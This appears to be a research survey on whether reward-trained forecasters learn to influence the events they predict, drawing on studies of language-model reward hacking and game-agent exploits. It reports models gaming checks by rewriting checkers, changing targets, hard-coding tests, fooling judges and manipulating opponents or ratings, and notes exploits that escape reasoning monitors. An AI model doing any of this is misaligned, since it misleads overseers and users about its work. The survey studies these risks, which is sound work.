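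Retraining can also settle on a poor answer. In an example from Izzo and colleagues, a model chooses a number $\theta$ and pays a loss of $\theta$ times a random quantity, whose average depends on $\theta$. If that average is $\theta+0.5$, the best choice is −0.25, but retraining by small gradient steps ends at −0.5, where the average loss is the same as at zero. Izzo and colleagues' method instead estimates the influence term by comparing data from recently deployed versions of the model. These versions have to differ, so the method begins with several ordinary training steps. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, also emphasise that stable solutions can be far from optimal, and give conditions under which a learner can search for the optimum efficiently.

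Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the influence term either. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for environments that respond to a deployed policy all retrained the policy repeatedly, holding the environment's response fixed during each round. These methods were therefore aimed at finding stable policies rather than optimal ones.

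### When several forecasts share one outcome

Comparing forecasts within a group of rollouts can also hide the influence term. Suppose a training program samples forecasts of 50% and 60% in the worked case. If each forecast has its own readers and its own outcome, the 60% forecast scores −0.244 on average and the 50% forecast scores −0.25, so training favours 60%. If both forecasts instead concern one real event and readers see their average, 55%, the event's chance becomes 54%. The 60% forecast then scores −0.252 on average and the 50% forecast still scores −0.25, so training favours 50%.

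The bolder forecast made the event more certain, but both rollouts shared the changed outcome, so subtracting the group's average reward removed the benefit and left essentially the accuracy term. In live training such as Han and colleagues', this problem mostly doesn't affect a rare sales note, as described earlier. But when the model can influence the event only through the published number, comparisons within the group discourage it from doing so from the start.

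The influence term returns if the program publishes one sampled forecast per event and compares rewards across many similar events. But varying the forecast can't show any influence on questions that have already resolved, such as the Polymarket questions in *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), where a language model generated several forecasts for each question.

### How much variation is enough

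If a forecaster always gives the same forecast for the same evidence, the effects of the forecast and the evidence on the outcome cannot be separated in the resulting data. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove this for a setting in which each prediction affects only the outcome it concerns. They also prove that randomising the predictions makes the two effects separable, for every prediction that the random process can produce.

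Researchers tested whether varied forecasts reveal a forecast's effect by using census data on income, to which they added a simulated effect of the predictions. A model trained to predict outcomes from both the evidence and the earlier predictions failed badly when those predictions had been deterministic. When the researchers added random noise to the earlier predictions, the model performed as well on a new predictor's data as a model trained directly on that data. A small amount of noise was enough, although most of the experiments used 200,000 data points.

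Researchers have found two ways to identify a forecast's effect on the outcome without randomness. One works if the earlier predictor is more complicated than the real relationship between evidence and outcome. The other uses rounding. If a forecaster rounds to the nearest 10%, two events with almost identical evidence can receive forecasts of 60% and 70%, and a jump in outcomes between them shows the effect of the forecast. Both methods require the evidence and the forecast to have separate effects that add together.

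Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that organisations often have good reasons not to randomise. A lender, for example, can't assign interest rates at random just to see who repays. But a language model trained by reward usually samples its answers, so its forecasts vary without anyone planning an experiment, and an exploration bonus makes them vary more.

The width matters because luck easily hides small effects, as it did with the weaker sales notes. The table shows how many appearances a forecast needs to pass the same two-standard-error threshold in the worked case with $a=0.8$.

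| Forecast | Average gain over 50% | Standard deviation of one reward | Appearances needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0015 | 0.05 | 4,400 |
| 60% | 0.006 | 0.10 | 1,100 |
| 75% | 0.0375 | 0.23 | 150 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.30 | 16 |

A bonus that leads the forecaster to state 100% occasionally therefore reveals the effect far faster than one that turns 50% into 55%.

With other responses, narrow variation can miss the best-scoring forecast altogether. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run is

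$$f(p)=p-\tfrac{3}{2}(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. Under the Brier score, the formula gives these expected rewards:

| Forecast of a bank run | Resulting chance | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | −0.054 |

A forecaster that starts at 10% and varies its forecasts only slightly will drift to about 3%, which happens to make a run a little less likely. From there, any small change lowers its reward. Only forecasts above about 92% score better than 3%, and the best one, 100%, makes a run almost certain. A bonus for rare final answers, like the one Song and colleagues used for maths, would encourage the forecaster to try these high forecasts.

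Decisions with a threshold create a similar gap. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) adapts an example from earlier work in which someone has two options, with a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and picks the one with the higher forecast. An honest forecaster scores −0.25. If it claims that the better option has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one, and the forecaster scores about −0.19 because failure is easier to predict. Lowering the better option's forecast from 50% to 45% makes it less accurate without changing the choice, so the forecaster gains nothing from misreporting until that forecast falls below 25%.

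A learner needs to vary its forecasts less if it models how readers respond to them. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) uses the fact that publishing a forecast yields actual outcomes as well as a score. In the worked case, a learner that assumed a straight-line response could estimate the line from outcomes after forecasts of 40% and 60%. It could then calculate the score for a forecast of 100%, which is −0.10, without trying that forecast. An ordinary policy gradient reinforces only the forecasts it has sampled.

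### The experiments of Krueger and colleagues

In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built small environments to test which learning algorithms pursue an incentive to change their own future data. They called two of these environments unit tests, after the short checks programmers run on software.

In the first unit test, a model predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Predicting zero for both gives the lowest error at the current step. But if the prediction for one number exceeds 0.5, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails the test to the extent that it accepts a larger error now to make its next task easier.

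The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating at the current step, but a learner that always cooperates averages 0, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximise only their current reward, so a learner passes the test if it defects.

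Learners trained with ordinary gradient methods almost always passed both tests. *Population-based training* was then added, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The reward stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed both tests. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusual learner that does very well, and when copying, and therefore selection, happened more often.

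One reason for the cooperation is that selection can work over a longer period than each learner's own updates. When Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with a second policy-gradient learner that maximised total reward, cooperation also appeared, but only when that learner counted reward over more than one step. Population-based training produced cooperation even when it copied learners after every step, so there must be another reason. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now has probably cooperated before, and that its good score partly reflects the earlier choice.

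The experiment testing this explanation used Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent was *ε-greedy* with $\varepsilon=0.1$, so it chose at random one time in ten. If its previous action were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent tended to repeat its actions, so it mostly recorded cooperation after cooperation and defection after defection. This made cooperation look better than it was for the current step.

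Q-learning failed on three of five random seeds, cooperating about 80–90% of the time in those runs. It failed in ten of a larger set of 30 runs, which included these five. All 30 runs began with an artificial memory of defecting and being punished for it, and the first step rewarded the agent as if it had just cooperated. Without that kind of start, the agent always learned to defect.

This is weak evidence that exploration itself reveals incentives. The random tenth of the agent's actions did not depend on its previous action, so they allowed a fair comparison between cooperating and defecting. The misleading records came from the actions it chose out of habit. Krueger and colleagues report only one value of ε, so their results don't show whether more random actions would have made failure more or less common.

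Krueger and colleagues' third environment simulates a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who like what they see return more often. They trained a small neural network to predict clicks, with and without selection among 20 learners, and repeated the comparison 20 times. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the audience often narrowed to a single type of user after a few hundred steps.

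Some drift occurred without selection, because the environment's rules guarantee it. Selection added to the drift only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, and below that level it actually went with less drift. Here the researchers used copying alone, without random changes to the settings. The additional drift therefore came from differences that had arisen among the learners and from selection between them, with no exploration bonus. (Rotating learners between environments, which mostly prevented failures in the unit tests, did not help with the recommender.)

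### When the benefit arrives too late

The prisoner's dilemma also shows why random variation may not be enough. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. If training credits an action only with its immediate reward, the increase goes to whichever action the learner takes next. Random cooperation then earns 0.5 less than defection on average, and more exploration only makes the estimate of that loss more precise. If training also counts the next reward with weight $\gamma$, cooperating gains $\gamma-0.5$, so a learner can discover the benefit only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5.

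Whether training rewards a forecaster for influencing an event depends on which forecast's score the effect changes, not on how many days the effect takes. A sales note on Monday can raise the score of Monday's forecast even if the concert is on Friday, because the forecast is scored after the concert. But if the note mainly builds an audience that will respond to next month's forecasts, and training scores each forecast separately, the note raises the scores of next month's rollouts, whether or not those rollouts contain a note.

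Readers may also respond gradually. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) studies this situation with an algorithm that tracks the population's changing state. Suppose that in the worked case each forecast moves readers' expectations only a tenth of the way towards it. If the forecaster states 60% for long enough, the event's chance still reaches 58%. But changing one forecast now has a tenth of the effect on the event it concerns, so the influence term at 60% falls from +0.16 to +0.016. The accuracy term is still −0.04, which now outweighs it. Training on each event's own score therefore returns the forecaster to 50%, even though a forecaster who stated 100% for long enough would score −0.10 per event.

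### Influence without exploration

A forecaster can also start influencing events without exploration. Hudson, who proposes scoring forecasters against each other as a remedy, lists four ways this could happen without a training gradient that runs through the outcome.

The first is reasoning about the expected score. A model might consider several forecasts, predict how people would react to each, and state the one it expects to score best. In the bank example, a model that had learned about bank runs from its reading could forecast 100% without any earlier rollout in which that forecast had succeeded. Its probability of making that forecast could therefore be high before any bonus took effect.

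Selection outside the training run can have the same effect. Hudson mentions population-based training and economic competition. If customers keep the forecasting service with the best record, a service that always states 100% in the worked case would outscore an honest one by 0.15 per event, and the gap would be clear after about 100 independent events. Treutlein and Hudson describe a similar risk when engineers search for training settings that give the best total score over a long period. Hudson also allows that powerful models may come from some process other than gradient-based training.

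The remaining possibility is that a model trained on historical data generalises to influencing events. On resolved questions, a model that states what it believes gives the same forecasts as one that states whatever will score best, so the training data can't distinguish between them. Their forecasts would differ only once people could react to them. Treutlein and Hudson think that training on historical data may well produce the honest kind of model, because influencing outcomes brings no advantage there. But reward training can change a model's behaviour as well as its forecasts. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter forecaster learned to search less, cutting its attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per rollout while its accuracy improved. If such a model learned the general aim of raising its score, it could begin to influence events after release, even though it had never discovered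 through exploration during training that it could.

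## What language-model training runs show about rare exploits

The best available evidence on how models discover rare actions during training comes from language models that exploit flawed scoring in coding, maths and writing tasks. These reward hacks can serve as a proxy for outcome levers because a model has to try either kind of action before training can reinforce it. But a coding hack usually works every time and is rewarded within seconds, while a note to concert-goers works through other people, takes days and sometimes fails. Hacks are therefore easier to learn than levers, but most score only as high as a correct answer, whereas a lever can score higher than any honest forecast.

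No published study seems to have varied an entropy bonus, a curiosity bonus or the sampling temperature during training and then counted exploits. The nearest result is in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), which compares training algorithms. One of them, A3C, trains several copies of an agent in parallel, and the paper describes it as exploring aggressively. Under A3C, 34% of hacking patterns began suddenly, compared with an average of 24%. The algorithms also differ in ways other than exploration, so the gap may have another cause. The share of patterns that began suddenly also doesn't measure how much hacking occurred.

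Researchers have varied how common a hack is before training, how many rollouts each problem gets, and what the model already knows about hacking. Varying how common the hack is comes closest to testing an exploration bonus, because a bonus would work largely by making the hack more common.

### Planted words

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), by the AI company Prime Intellect, uses a hack simple enough for a program to detect without error. The company asked a one-billion-parameter model to write stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for using a particular word that the prompt never mentioned. Each run had 100 steps and a batch size of 128.

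| Rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

A sixth word, "whisper", appeared in 83.59% of stories from the start. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes a hack safe, because rare hacks follow the same path as common ones, but later.

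These runs show only what happens to hacks that are common enough for training to sample. All six starting rates match a whole number of appearances in 640 samples, or five batches of 128. If Prime Intellect used a sample of that size, "Tuesday" appeared in it once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One appearance in 640 is consistent with a true rate between about one in 25,000 and one in 115. At a rate of one in 640, a run of 12,800 rollouts would contain the word about 20 times even if the model learned nothing. A hack with a starting probability of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing in a run of this length.

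The time a word took to spread grew more slowly with rarity than in the softmax model described earlier, where a word that is five times as rare takes about five times as long. Here "midnight" was five times as rare as "forgotten" and took 1.6 times as long, while "copper" was five times as rare as "midnight" and took 2.5 times as long.

The rarest words took longer than they would have if the odds of using a word rose by a fixed factor at each step. Under that assumption, the odds for "forgotten" and "midnight" would both have to rise about 25% per step to match the table. At that rate, "copper" would have taken about 25 steps and "Tuesday" about 28. Prime Intellect attributes the delay to an early search phase, when few rollouts contain the word. An exploration bonus would help most in this phase.

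"Tuesday" was also at a disadvantage because it doesn't suit a story about an ancient forest. Rewarding it moved the model towards a different kind of story, which changed the frequency of nine other words Prime Intellect tracked by more than five percentage points. Rewarding "copper" changed almost nothing else, since a copper key fits into a fairy tale. The concert lever resembles "Tuesday" in this respect, because the note increases the reward only if the forecast changes with it.

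In other runs, the model also had a legitimate task. It had to write a short text that followed up to nine rules, such as using no commas, and the reward combined its score on the task with a hidden reward for the word "silver":

$$R = (1-w)\,R_{\text{task}} + w\,R_{\text{word}}.$$

When the model earned the task reward only by following every rule, it almost never succeeded, and half its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest rule counted, the model followed it from the start, and half its texts contained "silver" by step 47. When the model earned partial credit for seven rules and could keep improving, "silver" didn't appear in half its texts until step 77. Prime Intellect's explanation is that a hack spreads fastest when the model can learn nothing further from the task.

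A Brier score gives a forecaster something like partial credit, so for much of the training, learning to predict better should compete with changing the outcome as a way to improve the score. That competition would weaken once the forecaster had learned about as much as the evidence allows.

Prompts also changed the timing. Telling the one-billion-parameter model not to write about metals or metallic colours made "silver" take off at step 41 instead of step 64. In a model three times the size, "silver" took off at step 53 instead of step 66. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made related words more likely and that the "not" had little effect on the small models. These are single results from small models, but they suggest that the wording of a prompt can make a hack easier to find without any exploration bonus.

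### Common hacks that work

A hack has to earn reward as well as appear. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with another language model, the *judge*, deciding which answers earned a reward. Such judges sometimes accept empty answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of empty answer and calculated the *exposure* of each:

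$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,f.$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per training step (256 in these runs), $\hat p$ is the type's starting probability, and $f$ is the share of answers of that type that the judge accepts. Exposure is therefore the number of rewarded hacks one step would contain at the start of training.

Without any encouragement, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses, or about one in 9,200, belonged to any of the 14 types. In a full training run of 76,800 responses against an easily fooled judge, the model produced five such answers and did not learn to exploit the judge. Three more runs without encouragement, using the most vulnerable judge, gave the same result. These hacks were rare enough to be safe, at least in runs of this length.

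Lyu and colleagues then made the hacks more common. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of them with each type of empty answer. They counted a type as exploited when the rate of wrong answers of that type that fooled the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests, a much lower threshold than half of all rollouts.

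The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs that began with such examples. In all 12, it first exploited the type with the highest exposure. The type the judge accepted most often came first in only six of these runs, and the most common type came first in only two. Lyu and colleagues also did six further runs with only two added types, chosen so that one was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure predicted the first exploited type in these runs too.

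Each type had received between 234 and 804 rewards before its onset, and doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset. No type with an exposure below 1.92 reached onset in the main runs.

In this set-up, a concert lever that works 95% of the time and has a starting probability of one in 10,000 would have an exposure of about 0.024. That is about 80 times too low, so a bonus that made the lever ten times as common would still not be enough for a run of 300 steps. If the lever's frequency stayed the same, it would take about 9,600 steps to receive 234 rewards.

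These thresholds don't apply to all training runs. "Tuesday" started with about 0.2 rewarded appearances per step, yet nearly half of the stories contained it after 100 steps. Prime Intellect's learning rate was 100 times that of Lyu and colleagues, and the models and tasks also differed.

Exploration might also matter after the model has found its first hack. In several runs, the model later switched to a type of hack that the judge accepted more often. This could happen only if the model was still producing that type. In one run, the more successful type had disappeared from the model's responses, and the model kept using the first. A forecaster might likewise settle on a common but weak way of influencing events. A bonus that kept rarer actions in its rollouts would make it more likely to switch to a stronger one.

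Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. In seven pairs of runs that differed only in the set of problems, the model exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. On hard problems, most other answers earned nothing, so division by the group's standard deviation gave an accepted hack about 2.6 times the advantage that it had on easy ones. (The two sets also came from partly different sources.)

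For forecasters, difficulty would matter for a different reason. An action that changes the outcome can improve a forecaster's score most when the event's probability is close to 50%, because even the best honest forecast scores poorly there.

### More rollouts and different curricula

*SimHack* reports 325 training runs, using 33 recipes, in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In most runs, the prompt said a function called run_tests() would check the solution, and a model could earn full reward by writing its own version of that function. In the others, a model could earn full reward by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

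The recipes varied in model size, the choice and order of problems, the number of rollouts per problem, the learning rate and the strength of the KL penalty. The team lists no entropy bonus. It kept the sampling temperature at 0.7 and, at each step, discarded the least likely tokens that made up the last 5% of probability. Both settings make a model's outputs less varied than sampling directly from its policy would.

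Increasing the rollouts per problem from 16 to as many as 64 could make hacking start earlier. The team thinks this is because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. But using 64 rollouts per problem also raised the rollouts per step from 256 to 1,024, and a lone success gets a larger advantage in a larger group. The comparison can't separate discovery from these effects, and an exploration bonus would change discovery without changing the batch size.

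A higher starting rate of hacking did not always lead to an earlier onset, and in one comparison the model that hacked more at first took substantially longer. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the results of Lyu and colleagues, who predicted which of several hacks would come first within a single run, where the model, problems and settings were the same for every hack. *SimHack* compared separate runs, where differences in the training recipe could outweigh the starting rate.

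The timing of onset also depended on luck. When the team used five runs of a recipe to predict the median onset of five more runs of the same recipe, the average error was 23.5%. The team's simulator, fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%. Without one recipe that had a low learning rate, these averages rise to about 27% and 13%. Both methods had an error of exactly zero on that recipe, which would happen if none of its runs reached onset, since the team then recorded the final step instead.

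The order of the problems, or *curriculum*, had a large effect on onset. Starting with easy problems led to earlier onset than many other orders, possibly because it leaves the hard problems until last, and correct answers to those are too rare to compete much with hacks. The team used its simulator to choose four curricula that seemed likely to delay hacking. In real training, onset came 96.6% later on average with these curricula than with four standard orders, and the models wrote 4.7% more correct solutions without hacking before onset.

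Reordering the problems nearly doubled the time before hacking became dominant, even though the sampling settings were unchanged. An experiment on exploration bonuses would therefore have to keep the order fixed and repeat each run many times. Otherwise, researchers could easily mistake the effect of problem order or luck for an effect of the bonus.

The simulator also suggested which problems were spreading the habit. In the runs with visible examples, many programs were poor solutions that happened to pass the examples. Programs with obvious hard-coded answers were much rarer at first but eventually dominated. This fits the multiplication experiment described earlier, in which a wrong answer did better if the checker accepted it on many problems.

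### What the model already knows

Models are also more likely to try some hacks than others. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle that required combining several numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the program that checked the answer, so it could earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the checker.

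Two of the eight models learned to cheat from reward alone. The other six got better at the puzzle instead, even though training gave them about 160,000 chances to find a hack by accident (4,000 problems with eight rollouts each, repeated five times).

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning. The stronger model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't solve a puzzle, and 1.2% of the solutions contained a hack. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked at the start of reinforcement learning, but hacking rates in two of them later peaked at 80% to 90%. For one of these two, removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Another model, with eight billion parameters, never learned to cheat with or without those solutions.

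The examples also determined how a model cheated. A seven-billion-parameter model that had seen them rewrote the checker in almost every hack. A three-billion-parameter model that had learned from reward alone always changed the target. In one response, it failed to reach 57, suggested that the puzzle might contain a mistake, and then set the target to 175, which it could reach. A forecaster could similarly discover a way to change the outcome it is predicting, for example by adding advice meant to be helpful that happens to affect the event.

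Sampling temperature affected these models only after training. The model that had seen examples cheated 85.0% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 96.3% of the time when it always chose the most likely token. The concert example predicts an increase when a habit is already the most likely response. The model that had learned from reward alone cheated about 60% of the time at both settings.

The behavior carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, the seven-billion-parameter model used a shortcut in 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the number puzzle, and in 38% afterward. Here the model hard-coded answers to the visible tests rather than rewriting the checker. Another language model labelled the solutions, and its labels agreed only moderately to substantially with those of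 human reviewers. A forecaster that learned to influence one kind of event might similarly look for ways to influence others.

In Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues studied models that learned to hack coding tasks from the company's own training. The researchers gave the models knowledge of the hacks, so the experiment can't show how often a model would discover them unaided. According to Khalifa and colleagues, the models went on to sabotage safety-related code and cooperate with malicious users in unrelated settings.

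Discovery without such help can be slow. The non-profit research group EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with a hint from which a model could deduce the exploit. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen 3 models learned the exploits very slowly or not at all, despite many changes to the training. In one run, the measure of hacking rose one-fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that rise came from honest attempts whose bugs the weak checker missed. The models learned to hack much faster when the prompt asked them to look for exploits.

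EleutherAI then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit about 25% of the time, but Qwen did so less than 5% of the time.

A model's ability to carry out an exploit doesn't show how often it will try it. A forecaster may know how to write a persuasive note and still almost never attach one to its forecast. Telling the model to look for ways to affect the event would probably make such attempts more common far more efficiently than an entropy bonus, which spreads its extra probability over everything the model might write.

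### Accidental exploits

A model can also exploit a checker without planning to. In a second study, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on exploits, saved copies of the model during training, and searched the reasoning behind each successful exploit for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". The reasoning contained no such words in 62.5% of 56 exploits from an early copy and 16.7% of 192 exploits from a later one. EleutherAI describes the early exploits as looking accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to produce code that fooled the checker.

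This was supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show that reinforcement learning goes through the same stages. A model can also plan an exploit without using any of the words on the list. But if the early exploits really were accidental, a forecasting model could first find a way to change the outcome without intending to influence anyone, and an engineer who monitored its reasoning for signs of manipulation could miss the rollouts that started the behavior.

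Accidental exploits also make starting probabilities hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate these probabilities with *importance sampling*, which avoids generating millions of responses. The researchers gave the model the beginning of a line of reasoning that tended to lead to an exploit, counted how often an exploit followed, and gave each result less weight the less likely the model was to have begun that way itself. For the first saved copy of the model, this gave an estimate of three in a billion. The measured rate was about three in 10,000, although this was based on only two exploits in roughly 10,000 attempts. The researchers had used the method to look for deliberate exploits, but most of the actual exploits came from reasoning that showed no sign of them.

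With a forecaster, the same mistake could make an engineer think that an action that changes the outcome was far too rare for training to find. Direct sampling avoids this mistake only for fairly common behaviours. Lyu and colleagues sampled 4,000 responses from each model they tested and found every type that could win. A behaviour with a starting probability of one in 10,000 would be missing from 67% of samples that size.

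### Reasoning training and new tasks

Comparing models before and after reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of its overall effect. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) tested four pairs of models, each an earlier model and a version trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. They used eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something its users wouldn't want. The trained version did this more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% on coding tasks and 43% on the others.

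Another task included something close to an outcome lever. The model acted as a customer-service agent and had to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. It could raise its average rating by leaving out the link when a customer was angry. This would change who gave a rating, much as the news recommender described earlier could change its audience.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) similarly compares DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version of the same model after reinforcement learning, on multi-step tasks that require tools. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and warns against generalising from a single model family.

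These comparisons support the idea that training by reward makes models more inclined to use shortcuts, even in tasks they haven't seen. They can't show how much exploration contributed, because reinforcement learning also makes models more capable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models sometimes made too little progress on a task to reach a point where they could cheat.

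Longer thinking had a smaller effect. All six models tested exploited the tasks more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Two Claude models exploited the tasks at least as often with no reasoning as with high effort. More thinking gives a model more time to find a possible exploit, but also more time to reject it.

### Discovery over repeated games

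A model can discover a hack without any change to its parameters. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had five models play ten games of Wordle in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The models could also open a set of files, one of which contained the hidden word. Two never opened that file, and the other three often played several games before they did. Once a model had opened it in one game, it almost always did so again.

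A model that has found the answer file repeats the exploit partly because it retains the file's location. After release, a forecaster with access to its past forecasts and their results could likewise learn that certain notes tend to be followed by better scores.

Roth and colleagues also tested 12 models on a wider set of games. In some two-player games, a model could write to a file whose contents would appear in its opponent's instructions. Of their hacks, this is the closest to an outcome lever because it changes what another player does. It was also the rarest, and models tried it in 3.8% of trials on average, whereas they exploited a bug in a game's code in 34.8%. Seven of the 12 never tried it, but Gemini 3.1 Pro tried it in 31.4% of its trials. The two hacks came from different games and may not have been equally easy to find, so the gap doesn't prove that models are reluctant to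 manipulate an opponent. But it is a reason for caution in using rates of coding exploits to predict how often a forecaster would try to influence people.

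## What agents in games and simulated markets show

Researchers have varied exploration more directly in video games and simulated markets than in language models. In games, agents that explored more widely have found scoring bugs they would otherwise never have reached. The results from markets are more mixed, because some agents seem to keep prices high only when they explore too little.

### Agents built to find bugs

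An exploration bonus can greatly increase how much of a game an agent sees. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) compared agents that played *Montezuma's Revenge*, which has 24 rooms in each level, with and without a count-based bonus. After 50 million frames, the agent with the bonus had seen 15 rooms and the agent without it had seen two. An agent can't exploit a bug in a room it hasn't reached, though the experiment didn't count bugs.

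Game companies have since used such bonuses to look for bugs. In *Improving Playtesting Coverage via Curiosity Driven Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), Gordillo, Bergdahl and colleagues trained 320 agents at Electronic Arts on a map 500 metres square, with climbable walls and elevators. The agents received rewards for reaching new places rather than for playing well. They got 0.5 for reaching a point more than five metres from any earlier one, and this reward fell steadily to zero over 500 visits to that point.

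In about 24 hours, the agents covered 90% of the points that the researchers thought reachable. They escaped through a wall segment whose collision box the researchers had deliberately removed, and found every planted spot where a player could get stuck. They also found bugs that nobody had planted. At one corner they could climb a wall that players were supposed to pass by elevator, and the physics engine threw them into the sky from a gap between two objects.

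Gordillo and colleagues compared the curious agents with a policy that moved at random from the same kinds of starting points. The random policy reached only the easily accessible areas, but it both lacked the bonus and did not learn. They do not report how many bugs it found. The experiment therefore shows that agents trained only on novelty can find bugs, but not how many of those bugs they found because of the bonus.

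The bonus counted positions in the game world rather than button combinations, and it gave no reward for finding a bug in itself. The agents learned to climb the wall because it led to new positions.

More recent work doesn't isolate the bonus either. Ferdous, Kifetew and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity Driven Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for 3D Game Testing*, found that several curious agents working together covered more of a 3D game in less time than a single reinforcement learning agent. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) looks for exploits in the hockey game NHL26 that let a player score on a high percentage of shots. It tries to make trained agents' behaviour more varied while keeping their scoring as high as possible. This goal is closer to the forecaster's case than map coverage is, because the exploits have to raise the score.

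### Scoring bugs in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) found a scoring bug while trying to solve the game. Their program keeps an archive of situations it has reached, each with the best route to it so far. It repeatedly picks a situation, favouring those it has visited less often, then restores the game to that point and takes random actions. It saves any new situations, and replaces an old route if the new one scores more or matches its score in fewer steps. This stage uses neither a neural network nor a reward bonus.

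Of 100 runs, 57 finished the first level. In 51 of those 57, the highest-scoring route used a little-known bug called the "treasure room curse". A particular sequence of actions lets the agent stay in the last room of the level, where gems worth 1,000 points keep appearing.

Finding the bug required exploration. According to Ecoffet and colleagues, earlier learning algorithms without intrinsic rewards had never finished the first level, with up to 22 billion frames of play. The bug came to dominate because the archive keeps higher-scoring routes, not because exploration led to it more than to other ways of playing.

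Better exploration can also uncover legitimate ways to score. In a second version, Ecoffet and colleagues gave the program information about the agent's position, room, level and keys, and made it favour situations in the furthest level it had reached. None of the highest-scoring routes used the bug. The best agent trained from these routes solved 1,441 levels, whereas only one of the 100 runs in the first version had finished the second level. Staying in one room was probably no longer the best way to score, because ordinary progress now earned so many points. Similarly, Prime Intellect's hidden word spread more slowly while the model could still improve at its legitimate task.

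The search method in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) uses a curiosity signal directly. It runs many copies of the game at once and restarts failed copies from the one with the highest score. If several copies are tied, it chooses the one in the least familiar situation, as measured by random network distillation. The search found an undocumented bug. If an agent carrying a key jumps from a rope to a platform where a skull patrols, it loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can repeat this indefinitely. Mhammedi and Cohan blocked the bug by counting it as a failure in the search.

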